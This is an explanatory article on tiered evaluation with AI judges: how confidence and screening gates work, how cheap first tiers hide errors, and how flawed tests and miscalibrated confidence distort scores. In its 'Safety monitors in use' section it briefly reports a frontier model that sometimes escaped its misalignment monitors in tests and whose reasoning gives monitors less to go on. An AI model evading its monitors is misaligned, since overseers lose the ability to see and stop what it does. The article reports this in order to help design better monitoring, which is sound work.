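# Tiered evaluation with AI judges: escalating hard cases and finding the errors made early

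## How tiered evaluation works and where its errors arise

Tiered evaluation judges a large number of cases at several levels of cost. A cheap check or a small model judges every case first, and only some cases go on to a stronger model or a person. A case may be a chatbot's answer, a pair of answers to rank, a student's essay, or a message that might break a platform's rules. Each level of judgement is a *tier*, and a sequence of tiers in which every case stops at the first one with authority to settle it is a *cascade*. Companies and researchers build cascades because their best judge usually costs too much to run on every case. Many verdicts, often most of them, therefore come from the weaker judge and are not checked by any later tier, so whether a cascade reduces error or only hides it depends largely on how accurate those verdicts are.

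### AI judges and what they cost

An AI judge is a language model, or a smaller related model, that assesses the output of another system or a person. It receives the case and written instructions, often a rubric (a list of criteria), and returns a verdict such as "correct", "the second answer is better" or "level 3 of 5". Human raters can apply subtle criteria, but there are never enough of them. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, which helps little when a question has many good answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capable language model can apply a rubric at scale. People can also adapt the model to a new task by rewriting the rubric.

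The strongest judges reason before they answer, and vendors charge for that reasoning. Li and colleagues measured a cost of about $12 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, at a low reasoning setting. A million judgments would therefore cost about $12,000, and that cost recurs with every new version of the model under test. They compared it with JEV, a commercial judge from the company TypeSafe that writes no text and returns only a probability for each permitted answer. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, 277 times less, and its median response time was 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

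The cost gap also exists for vendors' cheaper language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared such models with JEV and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, and found that the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much. JEV made the study's roughly 5,000 judgments for about six cents. Companies that filter live traffic also need to limit their use of computing power. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches, and the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its reasoning judge reviews.

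A cheap first tier is a good idea only if its weakness is concentrated in certain kinds of case, as JEV's is. On RewardBench, which tests ordinary preferences between two answers, JEV and GPT-6 both scored 92.5%. On JudgeBench, where the judge often has to work out for itself whether a piece of mathematics, code or logic is right, JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%. If something could tell these two kinds of case apart in advance, the expensive judge could handle just the second kind.

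### Two kinds of gate

The rule that decides which cases go further is the gate, and it comes in two basic designs.

A *confidence gate* accepts any first-tier verdict whose confidence meets a threshold. It escalates the remaining cases to a stronger judge, the *fallback judge*, whose verdict replaces the first. Li and colleagues used JEV's highest probability as its confidence. With a threshold of 0.9 on 4,850 benchmark items, JEV would settle 3,744 and GPT-6 would receive the other 1,106.

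In a *screening gate*, one first-tier verdict, such as "not flagged" or "failed", ends the review, and the other sends the case to the next tier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the system card for a 2025 product that browses and acts on a user's behalf, describes one. A fast classifier checks whether a piece of content concerns biology, and the review ends if it does not. Otherwise, a reasoning model determines which category of biological threat the content falls into, if any, and so whether the user may see it.

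The two designs can be hard to tell apart, since a screening classifier usually has a confidence threshold of its own. They differ in whether both outcomes can end the review. With a screening gate, only "not biology" ends it, so an item wrongly labeled "not biology" is never corrected, while one wrongly labeled "biology" is reviewed again, and the only harm is the monetary cost of that review. With a confidence gate, either label can end the review, so mistakes in both directions can stand if the first tier is confident in them.

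### Origins

Confidence gates are much older than language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of naming it. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the best balance. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. The field calls the ability to withhold an answer the reject option, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version.

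Suppose a verdict has probability *p* of being right, an error costs *e* and a rejection costs *r*. Accepting the verdict costs (1 − *p*) × *e* on average, so rejecting it is cheaper whenever *p* < 1 − *r*/*e*. If an error costs a dollar and a rejection ten cents, the evaluator should reject every verdict with less than a 90% chance of being right. This rule is harder to apply in a cascade, because rejected cases go to another judge who may also be wrong, and few evaluators know their costs this exactly when they choose a threshold.

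Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, applied cascades to commercial language models. Their system sends a question to a cheap model, and a small trained scorer rates how reliable the answer is. If the score is above that model's threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, it sends the question to the next model. In a case study on predicting the direction of gold prices from financial headlines, the system learned to call GPT-J first, then J1-L, then GPT-4. It accepted GPT-J's answers if they scored above 0.96 and J1-L's if they scored above 0.37, and used GPT-4 for the rest. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could outperform GPT-4 because on about 6% of the headlines GPT-4 was wrong and a cheaper model was right.

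FrugalGPT's better-known figure, a saving of up to 98%, comes from a different operating point, according to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026). Both figures are based on the models and prices of early 2023. Later systems have mostly changed how the gate decides when to escalate. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes one that escalates when several models disagree and needs no trained scorer. The paper also notes that cascades still save less when the small model often fails, because the large model then runs too. Tiered evaluation uses the same mechanism as FrugalGPT, but its tiers produce verdicts rather than answers to questions.

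Screening gates have a separate ancestry in the face-detection software of the early 2000s.

### The basic measures of error

Take a judge whose job is to flag harmful messages.

- A *false positive* is a flag on a harmless case: the judge flags a recipe for bread.
- A *false negative* is a harmful case without a flag: a working phishing email passes as ordinary post.
- *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the judge flags: 96 flags on 100 harmful messages give a recall of 0.96.
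- *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy: of 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 should be right.
- *AUROC* is the chance that a correct verdict, drawn at random, carries higher confidence than a wrong one drawn at random: at 0.5 confidence is no better than a coin for telling them apart, and at 1 it always ranks them properly.

Recall is the first figure to check for a screening gate, because later tiers never see what the first tier misses. OpenAI set its biology classifier's threshold to reach a recall of at least 0.95 and reports 0.960, so about 4% of the biology-related content in its test would not have reached the second tier. The classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are right, was 0.737. Roughly a quarter of what it escalated therefore had nothing to do with biology, which OpenAI says it accepted for the sake of recall. The reasoning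 model that reviews the classifier's flags had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647. Multiplying the two recalls would not give a valid figure for the whole system, because OpenAI tested the classifier on something like ordinary traffic and the reasoning model on deliberately hard examples, including some that an earlier version had got wrong.

A confidence gate needs both good ranking and tolerable calibration, and one does not guarantee the other. If a judge gave every correct verdict a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.9 would accept every error. Li and colleagues found that JEV had an AUROC of 0.88 on RewardBench, 0.73 on JudgeBench and 0.83 on HaluEval, where the judge must check answers against supplied evidence. On free-form responses with no reference to check against, JEV's average confidence was 0.91, though it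 agreed with only 53.5% of the human labels. Its AUROC there was 0.498, about the same as chance, so no threshold would make the gate work.

Chow's rule has the same problem, because *p* in the formula is the true probability and a real system has only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer.

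### A worked example: 1,000 cases

Suppose a confidence gate splits 1,000 cases as follows.

| | Cases | Wrong verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the first tier | 700 | 35 | 95% |
| Escalated to the fallback judge | 300 | 30 | 90% |
| Whole cascade | 1,000 | 65 | 93.5% |

Suppose an expert checks the system by rereading all 300 escalated cases and finds 30 errors. These don't include any of the first tier's 35 errors, which are more than half of the total. Correcting everything the expert found would raise accuracy to only 96.5%.

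The blind spot gets worse if the first tier deteriorates while staying just as confident. If it gets 105 of its 700 kept cases wrong, the cascade's accuracy drops to 86.5%, but the gate still escalates the same 300 cases, with the same 30 errors in them. An inspector who reads only escalated cases would see no change. A wrong verdict on a kept case is a *hidden error* because the case never reaches the later tiers, so they cannot reveal the mistake, however good they are.

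The inspector can't use the judge's accuracy on escalated cases to estimate its accuracy on the kept ones, because the gate escalates the doubtful cases. In Li and colleagues' data, JEV was right on 94.7% of the items above the 0.9 threshold and 67.7% of those below it, so checking only the items below would have greatly underestimated its accuracy on those above. If a judge is confidently wrong, the same check could just as easily overestimate its accuracy.

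Escalation would not necessarily have fixed a hidden error. If the fallback judge would have made the same 35 mistakes, sending it all 700 kept cases would not have improved accuracy. If it would have judged 25 of those 35 correctly and made no new mistakes elsewhere, the gate lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The cascade's own records would be the same in both scenarios.

Li and colleagues could tell which of these held for JEV because they ran both judges on every item and had labels for all items. At the 0.9 threshold, 198 of the cascade's roughly 475 errors were on kept cases. GPT-6 did slightly worse on those cases, at 94.4%, so on this data the gate hid many errors but didn't increase the total. The count of 198 is probably too high, because 171 of those errors come from HaluEval. When the researchers had a person recheck a sample of that benchmark, only 10 of JEV's 30 apparent errors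 were confirmed, and most of the rest were mistakes in the labels.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a more severe form of the same overlap. When JEV was wrong and most confident, which is when a gate keeps its verdict, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Using a stronger judge on such cases adds cost with very little benefit.

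### Three questions inside "downstream bias"

People who distrust cheap first tiers often worry about "downstream bias". The term conflates three questions, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

When a case is kept, any error by the first judge stands because the first verdict is final. When a case is escalated, the error stands unless the fallback judge corrects it. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 gave the right verdict on 60 of the 75 pairs that JEV misjudged. The other 15 were *shared errors*, cases that both judges got wrong in the same way, so escalating between these two judges would not correct them.

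An early error can change a later verdict only if the later judge sees the first verdict. In the cascade of Li and colleagues, GPT-6 judged each escalated case without seeing JEV's output, so the 15 errors they shared arose because the pairs were hard for both, not because JEV influenced GPT-6. A designer may prefer to show the fallback judge the first verdict, which gives that judge more information but, as the same researchers note, makes its errors depend on the first judge's. It would then be impossible to tell from the final verdicts alone whether a shared error came from this influence or arose independently.

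Errors shift the final score more when they lean in one direction. Suppose each verdict in the earlier 1,000-case example is a pass or a fail. If all 35 hidden errors fail good answers, they lower the measured pass rate by 3.5 percentage points. If 18 fail good answers and 17 pass bad ones, the rate falls by only 0.1 points, though accuracy is 93.5% either way.

Real judges do lean toward one kind of error. On HaluEval, JEV caught false answers about as often as GPT-6 (80.1% against 79.6%) but accepted fewer correct ones (94.4% against 97.1%), so its whole deficit came from rejecting correct answers. A fallback judge can offset such a lean on the cases it receives, unless it leans the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch report that on six of seven sets of graded work, from learners' essays to chatbot dialogues, JEV and all three language models gave lower scores on average than human raters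 did. They add that unwritten conventions among the raters could explain the gap, in which case the judges may have read the work well enough but graded it more harshly.

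## Putting simple checks in front of complex ones

Today's screening gates build on face-detection software that had to judge millions of cases, almost all negative. *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2001) described a program that moves a small window across a photograph, at many sizes, and decides at each position whether the window contains a face. One of the paper's test sets had 507 faces and 75 million windows.

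The program runs up to 32 classifiers on each window, starting with the simplest. The first checks two patterns of light and dark, such as whether the eyes are darker than the cheeks, and takes about 60 processor instructions. The program discards a window as soon as any classifier rejects it, so a window counts as a face only if it passes all 32. The full sequence has over 80,000 operations, but the average window needed 270 instructions because most windows failed early.

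### Why the rates multiply

Viola and Jones explain the design with a ten-stage example, in which each stage is one tier. Suppose each stage keeps 99% of the faces that reach it and 30% of the non-faces. After ten stages, about 90% of the faces remain (0.99¹⁰), along with about six in a million non-faces (0.30¹⁰).

If stage *i* keeps a share *d*ᵢ of the faces that reach it, a cascade of *k* stages keeps a share *D* = *d*₁ × *d*₂ × … × *d*ₖ of all the faces that enter. The same formula works for non-faces. It doesn't assume that the stages are independent, because Viola and Jones define each stage's rate on the examples that reach that stage. If 1,000 faces enter and the first stage keeps 990, the second stage's rate is the share of those 990 that it keeps, so multiplying the two rates gives the share of the original 1,000 that pass both stages.

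The formula fails if someone tests each check separately on a full set of cases and multiplies the results. Suppose two checks each keep 90% of all faces. Together they keep 90% if they lose the same faces and 80% if they lose entirely different ones. The product, 81%, is right only if the losses are unrelated. The uncertainty is larger for non-faces, because two checks that each let through 30% of them could together let through between 0% and 30%.

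Later stages also have a harder job, because the non-faces that get past the first classifier look more like faces than most non-faces do. A second classifier of the same quality would reject a smaller share of what it receives, so Viola and Jones used larger classifiers in later stages, going from two features in the first to 200 in each of the last twenty. They also trained each later stage on non-faces that the earlier ones had wrongly accepted. This lets the last stages effectively search hundreds of millions of negative examples for the 10,000 or so that still fool the system, as Viola and Jones (2004) point out in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, a longer account of a version with 38 stages.

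After adding each stage, Viola and Jones measured the whole cascade on a validation set and loosened the new stage's threshold until the cascade again detected enough faces. Someone building a cascade of AI judges can similarly test the second tier on the cases the first tier sends it. A test on ordinary cases could make the second tier look much better than it will be in use.

### Why later tiers cannot restore lost recall

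No factor in the product can be greater than 1, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the lowest recall of any stage. If the first stage keeps 90% of faces, no later stage can raise the total above 90%. A later stage can reject a non-face that an earlier stage let through, because it examines that window again, but it never receives the faces that earlier stages discarded.

This is why Viola and Jones tuned their first classifier to avoid missing faces, even if it let through many non-faces. On validation data, the two-feature classifier kept 100% of the faces and 40% of the non-faces. It would be useless as a face detector, but as a screen it removes more than half of the later classifiers' work and loses almost no faces.

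They also tested whether splitting the work reduced accuracy by training one classifier with 200 features and a cascade of ten classifiers with 20 features each. The two were about equally accurate, and the cascade was nearly ten times faster. This is good evidence that a screening step need not increase error, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers had thousands of labeled faces, trained every stage for its place in the sequence, and could adjust each threshold against known answers. An evaluator who puts a keyword filter or a general-purpose small model in front of a strong judge usually has few of these advantages.

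### Which check should go first

If each check gives the same verdict regardless of its position, and any failure ends the review, the order of the checks affects how much work the review takes but not which cases survive, because a case has to pass every check in any order.

Suppose checks A and B cost *a* and *b* per case and pass shares *p* and *q* of the cases they receive. Running A first costs *a* + *p* × *b* per case on average, since B runs only on what A passes. Running B first costs *b* + *q* × *a*. A should therefore go first if *a*/(1 − *p*) is smaller than *b*/(1 − *q*). Each of these is the cost of a check divided by the share of cases it rejects, so the rule is to start with the check that costs least per rejection.

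The first check should be the one with the lowest cost per rejected case, which isn't always the cheapest check. Suppose check A costs one cent per case and rejects half of the cases, while check B costs two cents and rejects 90%. A costs two cents per rejection and B costs about 2.2 cents, so A should go first. If A rejected only 40%, it would cost 2.5 cents per rejection, and B should go first. This calculation assumes that each check rejects the same share of cases in either position. If both checks reject mostly the same cases, whichever runs second will reject few of those that remain, so the designer should measure both orders.

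It is usually easy to save money by putting a simpler AI judge first. At the prices that Li and colleagues measured, JEV is so much cheaper than GPT-6 Astra that putting it first would save money if it ended the review for more than about 0.4% of cases. Almost any screen does that, even a very bad one, so a saving is weak evidence that a screen is worth having. It is harder to determine how much accuracy is lost when the screen ends reviews early.

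The order of the checks also affects which failures are recorded. If an answer is over budget and cites a dead link, a cascade that checks the budget first will record only the budget problem. A developer who counts failures by type would then underestimate how often links are dead. Running every check on a small random sample of cases would give less biased counts.

### A safety screen on 10,000 outputs

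Suppose a company wants to find harmful outputs from a chatbot. It has 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful. A simple check flags some of the 10,000, and a strong judge reads only the flagged outputs.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Flagged, so the judge reads them | 150 | 490 | 640 |
| Not flagged, so the review ends | 50 | 9,310 | 9,360 |

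The judge confirms 135 of the 150 harmful outputs it reads, or 90%, so the system finds 135 of all 200, a recall of 67.5%. This equals the screen's recall of 75% multiplied by the judge's 90%. The two can be multiplied because the judge's 90% is its recall on flagged cases. The system misses 65 harmful outputs. The judge reads and clears 15 of them, and the other 50 are hidden errors that never reach it.

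The company's own records would make the screen look much better than this. Only flagged outputs can be confirmed as harmful, so any screen, however bad, would appear to catch every confirmed case, here 135 out of 135. The records would also understate the rate of harm, showing 135 harmful outputs in 10,000, or 1.35%, when the true rate is 2%.

Even a perfect judge would raise the system's recall only to 75%. If the company instead loosened the screen so that it flagged 190 of the harmful outputs, and the judge still confirmed 90% of them, recall would rise to 85.5%. If this also increased the harmless flags from 490 to 2,000, the judge would have to read 2,190 outputs instead of 640 and would find 36 more harmful ones. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $12 per 1,000 judgments, the extra reading would cost about $19, or roughly 50 cents for each additional harmful output found. Few companies would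 think that too much, but they couldn't learn of this option from the original system's records.

The screen's one advantage besides cost is that it and the judge together raise fewer false alarms than the judge would alone, because a harmless output counts as harmful only if both mislabel it. This might matter a great deal to a company that automatically suspends users.

### Safety monitors in use

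The two-tier biology monitor in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works in much the same way. Its topic classifier has a recall of 0.960 on all biology-related content, most of which may be innocent. The classifier could miss more or less than 4% of dangerous content, depending on whether that content is harder or easier to recognize than innocent content such as homework questions. A screen that sorts by topic should therefore also be tested for recall on the harmful cases within that topic.

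OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor for misaligned behavior in the company's newest flagship model, such as exceeding what it has permission to do. The monitor covers all use in which the model operates tools, which OpenAI acknowledges takes significant computing power. Software can log exactly whether the model used a tool, so no classifier has to judge the content to decide what to monitor. When the monitor raises a flag, a person decides what to do about it. Within OpenAI, the system pages people who can stop the work.

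A monitor's recall also depends on what it is monitoring. OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions overall, but that its reasoning is less informative to monitors than its predecessor's and that it could sometimes escape its monitors when instructed to try in tests. A screen's recall on ordinary traffic may therefore overstate its recall on a model that is working against it.

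Safety systems often combine several protections, and it is easy to miscalculate their combined recall. For cyber abuse, for example, OpenAI combines refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later detection and disruption of threats. In a screening gate, every tier has to catch a harmful case, so the recalls multiply. If any one protection can stop the harm by itself, the miss rates multiply instead.

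Suppose one check catches 90% of harmful requests, and a second catches 80% of the harmful requests it receives. If the second check receives only what the first one flags, and both must agree to block a request, the system catches 72% of harmful requests. If the second check receives only what the first one doesn't flag, and either can block a request, the system catches 98% but raises more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of the harmless requests it receives, the false alarm rate is 0.25% when both must agree and 9.75% when either can block.

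A designer who must not miss anything should therefore use some of the budget to have the judge read cases that the screen cleared, even if it can read only a few of them. If the main worry is false accusations, the designer should use the budget on cases that the screen flagged.

### Tests that trigger deeper testing

Developers can also use screening gates to decide how thoroughly to test a whole model. A developer might run automated tests on every new version and bring in outside experts only when a score crosses a preset threshold. Each case is then an entire model, and the complex check may take weeks of skilled work.

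The same arithmetic applies when screening models for danger, but an average miss rate is less reassuring. A company whose screen misses 4% of harmful messages can expect to miss about 40 in every 1,000. A developer that releases five models a year has too few cases to measure precisely what share of dangerous models its trigger for expert review would catch, and missing just one could be a disaster. A false trigger only wastes some expert time, so the trigger should be set low enough that the review often turns out to have been unnecessary.

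OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of acting on an early warning. Once OpenAI determined that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, it strengthened its safeguards and paused work that didn't comply with them. Astra eventually reached that level. OpenAI also introduced alignment evaluations that a model has to pass before internal use. After passing them, Astra went through a period of restricted deployment before more staff could use it as a coding agent.

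That second step is sensible, because an automated test covers only the situations its designers thought of. In an update to the card, OpenAI cautions that a lack of failures in its alignment evaluations does not prove the model is reliable in other settings. A failed test can be reason enough to stop a release, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. A developer that treats a pass as final is relying on its cheapest test to catch the problems that would do the most harm after release.

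### Rubrics in which one item can decide the score

The designs so far send a case from one judge to another. A rubric can also have gates inside it, so that failing one item removes the credit for others or makes checking them unnecessary.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) tests AI systems that search the web and write an answer with citations, on 130 tasks such as finding five pieces of furniture within a budget. Each task has its own tree-shaped rubric. The items at the bottom are yes-or-no checks, such as whether a web page supports a stated price, and a language model decides most of them. The scores then pass from each group of items to the item above it.

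Some items are *critical*. If a critical item fails, the item above it scores 0. If all the critical items pass, the score is the average of the non-critical items, or 1 if there are none. The paper calls this "gate-then-average".

In the furniture task, the budget is critical and the five pieces earn partial credit. An answer with four suitable pieces scores 0.8 if it is within budget and 0 if it isn't. Each piece has its own requirements, all critical, so a wardrobe that fails any of them earns nothing.

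The rubric also has *sequential* items. If one fails, the judge skips the items after it. For example, when the task is to find a certain paper and then its first author's email address, the judge doesn't need to check the address if the paper is wrong.

These rules suit many real tasks. A shopping list that costs twice the budget is a failure, and it would be strange to give it 80%. But the rules also make some judging errors affect the score much more than others. In the example, the score falls by 0.8 if the judge wrongly fails the budget item, but by only 0.2 if it wrongly fails one requirement of one suitable piece. An evaluator with limited time should therefore check the critical items near the top of the tree first.

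The researchers checked their judge and found it was right about 99% of the time, which looks impressive at first. A person reviewed 720 of its yes-or-no verdicts, on two answers to each of 15 tasks, and disagreed with 35. A developer who knew the system well then examined the disagreements and found that the person had been wrong in 27. One more disagreement came from conflicting sources, which left seven errors by the judge.

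However, 99% accuracy per item is less reassuring when a score depends on many items. The rubrics have 34 yes-or-no checks on average. If each has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, an answer has about a 29% chance of receiving at least one wrong verdict. Some wrong verdicts won't matter, because a failed gate has already made those items irrelevant. But *Mind2Web 2* also reports a success rate, which counts only answers with a perfect score, so a single wrong "no" makes a fully correct answer count as a failure. Errors compound in the same way in the Viola and Jones detector, which misses a face if any stage rejects it.

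The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic. Four of the seven errors occurred because the web page hid the relevant information in a collapsed section, which the judge's software couldn't read. Errors with a shared cause tend to fall on the same answers, so they affect fewer answers. But seven may be an undercount. The developer examined only the verdicts where the person and the judge disagreed, so any mistake they both made would have passed as correct.

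### When a simple check rejects good work

The clearest evidence that a simple check can go badly wrong comes from software testing, where checks seem most objective. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI model receives the code and a description of the problem, then writes a change. The benchmark runs one group of tests that should pass only if the change fixes the problem, and another that checks that it hasn't broken anything else. A change that fails any test is rejected without review by a person or AI judge.

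In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team verified any issue they raised. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 82 of the problems (59.4%), which OpenAI describes as extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written, even for the best model or person.

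In 49 of the 82, the tests depended on implementation details that the task didn't require. One problem was to make a diagramming tool read Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A model could solve the problem correctly, give its function another name, and fail with an import error before the tests checked what its code did.

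In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these problems came from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematics library, but its description covered only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven problems had assorted flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with unfair tests are bound to be common among those a model often fails, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit does establish that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed.

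OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems whose tests seemed nearly impossible to pass. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A flawed check can therefore reject more work from models that are better at the task than from models that have seen the answer, which can distort a comparison between them.

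OpenAI built the Verified set in 2024 to remove unfair problems from an earlier version of the benchmark. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and only 500 made it into the final set. Flaws remained despite this care, and they likely became so conspicuous because the models improved. Suppose a check rejects all bad solutions and 5% of good ones. If only 20 of 100 solutions are good, it will reject 80 bad ones and one good one, so about 1% of its rejections are wrong. If 90 are good, it will reject 10 bad ones and four or five good ones, so about 31% of its rejections are wrong. The same check can therefore be safe to trust when most work is bad and become a major source of error once most work is good.

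The problem is easier to fix when scores are high. A model that scores 80.9% fails fewer than 100 of the 500 problems, so a strong judge or a person could reread every failed solution. Solutions that pass the tests would be accepted without further review. This would rescue many of the good solutions that the tests reject, but bad solutions that pass because the tests are too lenient would go undetected.

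### When a check may end a review

A designer has to decide whether each outcome of a check should be final, treating "passed" separately from "failed", or "flagged" from "not flagged". Some rules follow from the examples above.

1. **Compare the cost of another look with the loss it would prevent.** Let *w* be the share of a check's final verdicts that are wrong, *k* the chance that the next tier would correct a wrong one, and *L* the loss from leaving it. Another look is worth paying for if *w* × *k* × *L* is more than it costs. In the 10,000-output example, 50 of the 9,360 unflagged outputs were harmful, so *w* is about 0.5%. If the judge would catch 90% of those at 1.2 cents per reading, the screen should end the review only if a missed harmful output costs the company less than about $2.50. The figure should be somewhat higher if the judge would also raise false alarms on the harmless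 outputs. The value of *w* has to come from a random sample of unflagged cases that a trusted judge has reread, since the system's own records can't supply it.

2. **A failure may be final if the check tests exactly what the task demands.** A total that exceeds a stated budget is a real failure. A missing function name is a failure only if the task specified the name. When a check tests a sign of good work that good work could lack, a failure should only raise a flag.

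3. **A technical fault is not a verdict.** An import error, a page that won't load or a test that fails on one operating system may have nothing to do with the quality of the work. The system should run the check again or send the case on.

4. **A pass may be final only if the check covers everything that matters.** Few simple checks do. A valid link doesn't mean that the page supports the claim, and a clean result on one set of safety tests doesn't mean that a model is safe elsewhere.

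5. **Skip later items only if they would be meaningless.** The email address of the wrong author is worthless. But if an answer gets one date wrong and then correctly explains four other events, a judge that stops at the date will lose useful information about the rest.

6. **Count how many checks can fail a case on their own.** One check that wrongly fails 1% of good work may be tolerable. Ten of them in a row can fail almost 10%. If a long list of critical items is unavoidable, the designer can send cases that fail only one of them to a stronger judge, since a single failure among many passes is where a mistaken check is most likely to have decided the outcome.

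7. **Test the check again when the systems under test improve.** Its error rate on good work may stay the same while the share of its rejections that are wrong goes from negligible to nearly a third.

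## Deciding when a cheap verdict may stand

Unlike a screening gate, which treats all cases with the same outcome alike, a confidence gate depends on the confidence in each individual verdict. Its designer therefore has to choose a measure of confidence and then a threshold for it.

### Three sources of confidence

The *label probability* is the measure of confidence that takes the least computation to obtain. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so when a judge has to answer "A" or "B", software can read both probabilities and use the higher one as the confidence. Li and colleagues built their JEV gate on scores of this kind.

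Label probabilities aren't always available. According to *Jagged Judges* (2026), many vendors of the most advanced models no longer expose them, partly because outsiders could use them to copy a model. They are also harder to interpret when a judge reasons before it answers, because the probability of "A" then depends on the argument the judge has just written. If it argued for A, that probability can be close to 1 even if a second run would have argued for B.

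The second source is *stated confidence*, which the judge reports when prompted, usually as a percentage. This works with any model that can follow instructions.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) proposes a third method, called *simulated annotators*. Asking several people which of two answers is better shows how contested a case is, and this method imitates that with one model. The model receives five past judgments by one person and predicts that person's verdict on the new case. The system repeats this with judgments from four other people and averages the probability of each answer across the five predictions. The answer with the highest average becomes the verdict, and that average is its confidence. If the simulated people disagree, the confidence falls toward 0.5.

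The researchers compared the three signals using *expected calibration error*. This is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight. The table shows their results on AlpacaEval, a set of paired chatbot answers. Each cell gives the calibration error (lower is better), then the AUROC (higher is better).

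| Judge | Label probability | Stated confidence | Simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.217 / 0.642 | 0.215 / 0.550 | 0.095 / 0.723 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.293 / 0.581 | 0.306 / 0.505 | 0.058 / 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.374 / 0.457 | 0.414 / 0.490 | 0.075 / 0.632 |

The large errors in the first two columns come from overconfidence. Mistral-7B's label probabilities are worse than chance for a gate, because an AUROC below 0.5 means that its wrong verdicts tended to carry more confidence than its right ones. Simulated annotators sharply reduced the calibration error for all three judges, but the ranking of verdicts by confidence is still mediocre. At an AUROC of 0.632, if you pair a wrong verdict with a right one, the wrong one has higher confidence more than a third of the time.

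Most of the improvement in calibration came from averaging over several varied prompts rather than from real people's preferences. When Jung and colleagues replaced the real labels in the examples with random ones, GPT-4-turbo's calibration error still fell from 0.217 to 0.113, about 85% of the full improvement. The real labels mattered more for ranking on TL;DR, a set of paired summaries of online posts, where they raised the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.755, while random labels raised it only to 0.734.

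### Confidence in newer judges

All three judges in that table are old models, far weaker than the ones companies use as judges today. More recent evidence on stated confidence is mixed, and it is worst for small models, which are the natural choice for a first tier. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, whether or not they are right. A threshold on those percentages can't separate right answers from wrong ones well. The spread of the model's output probabilities separated them substantially better.

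Larger models vary in how well calibrated they are. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions, using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, had the worst, 0.367. Several models were reasonably accurate but scored worse than a guesser with calibrated confidence. More reasoning and larger scale generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated. The models were stating confidence in their own answers, so their calibration could differ when they judge other systems' work.

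*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested AI judges on whether a summary is faithful to its source. It measured how much information about faithfulness a judge's stated confidence adds to its yes-or-no verdict. The added information shrinks toward zero in the leading proprietary models from after 2025. This is a good sign for their verdicts, but it doesn't establish that a stated 95% means 95% or, as a gate requires, that confidence is lower when the verdict is wrong.

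A verdict may also be unstable even when its confidence score from a single run is high. *Jagged Judges* stress-tested nine leading models on 14 judging tasks, such as detecting toxic text, and all nine changed their verdicts at substantial rates. If the first tier is very cheap, a designer could run it twice, presenting the case differently each time, and escalate whenever the two verdicts differ.

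A threshold applies only to the signal it was set for, so anyone who switches signals or moves to a new version of the judge has to set it again. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that one model can have well-calibrated probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. For a small first-tier judge, label probabilities are the sensible place to start, if the vendor exposes them.

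### When escalating is worth its cost

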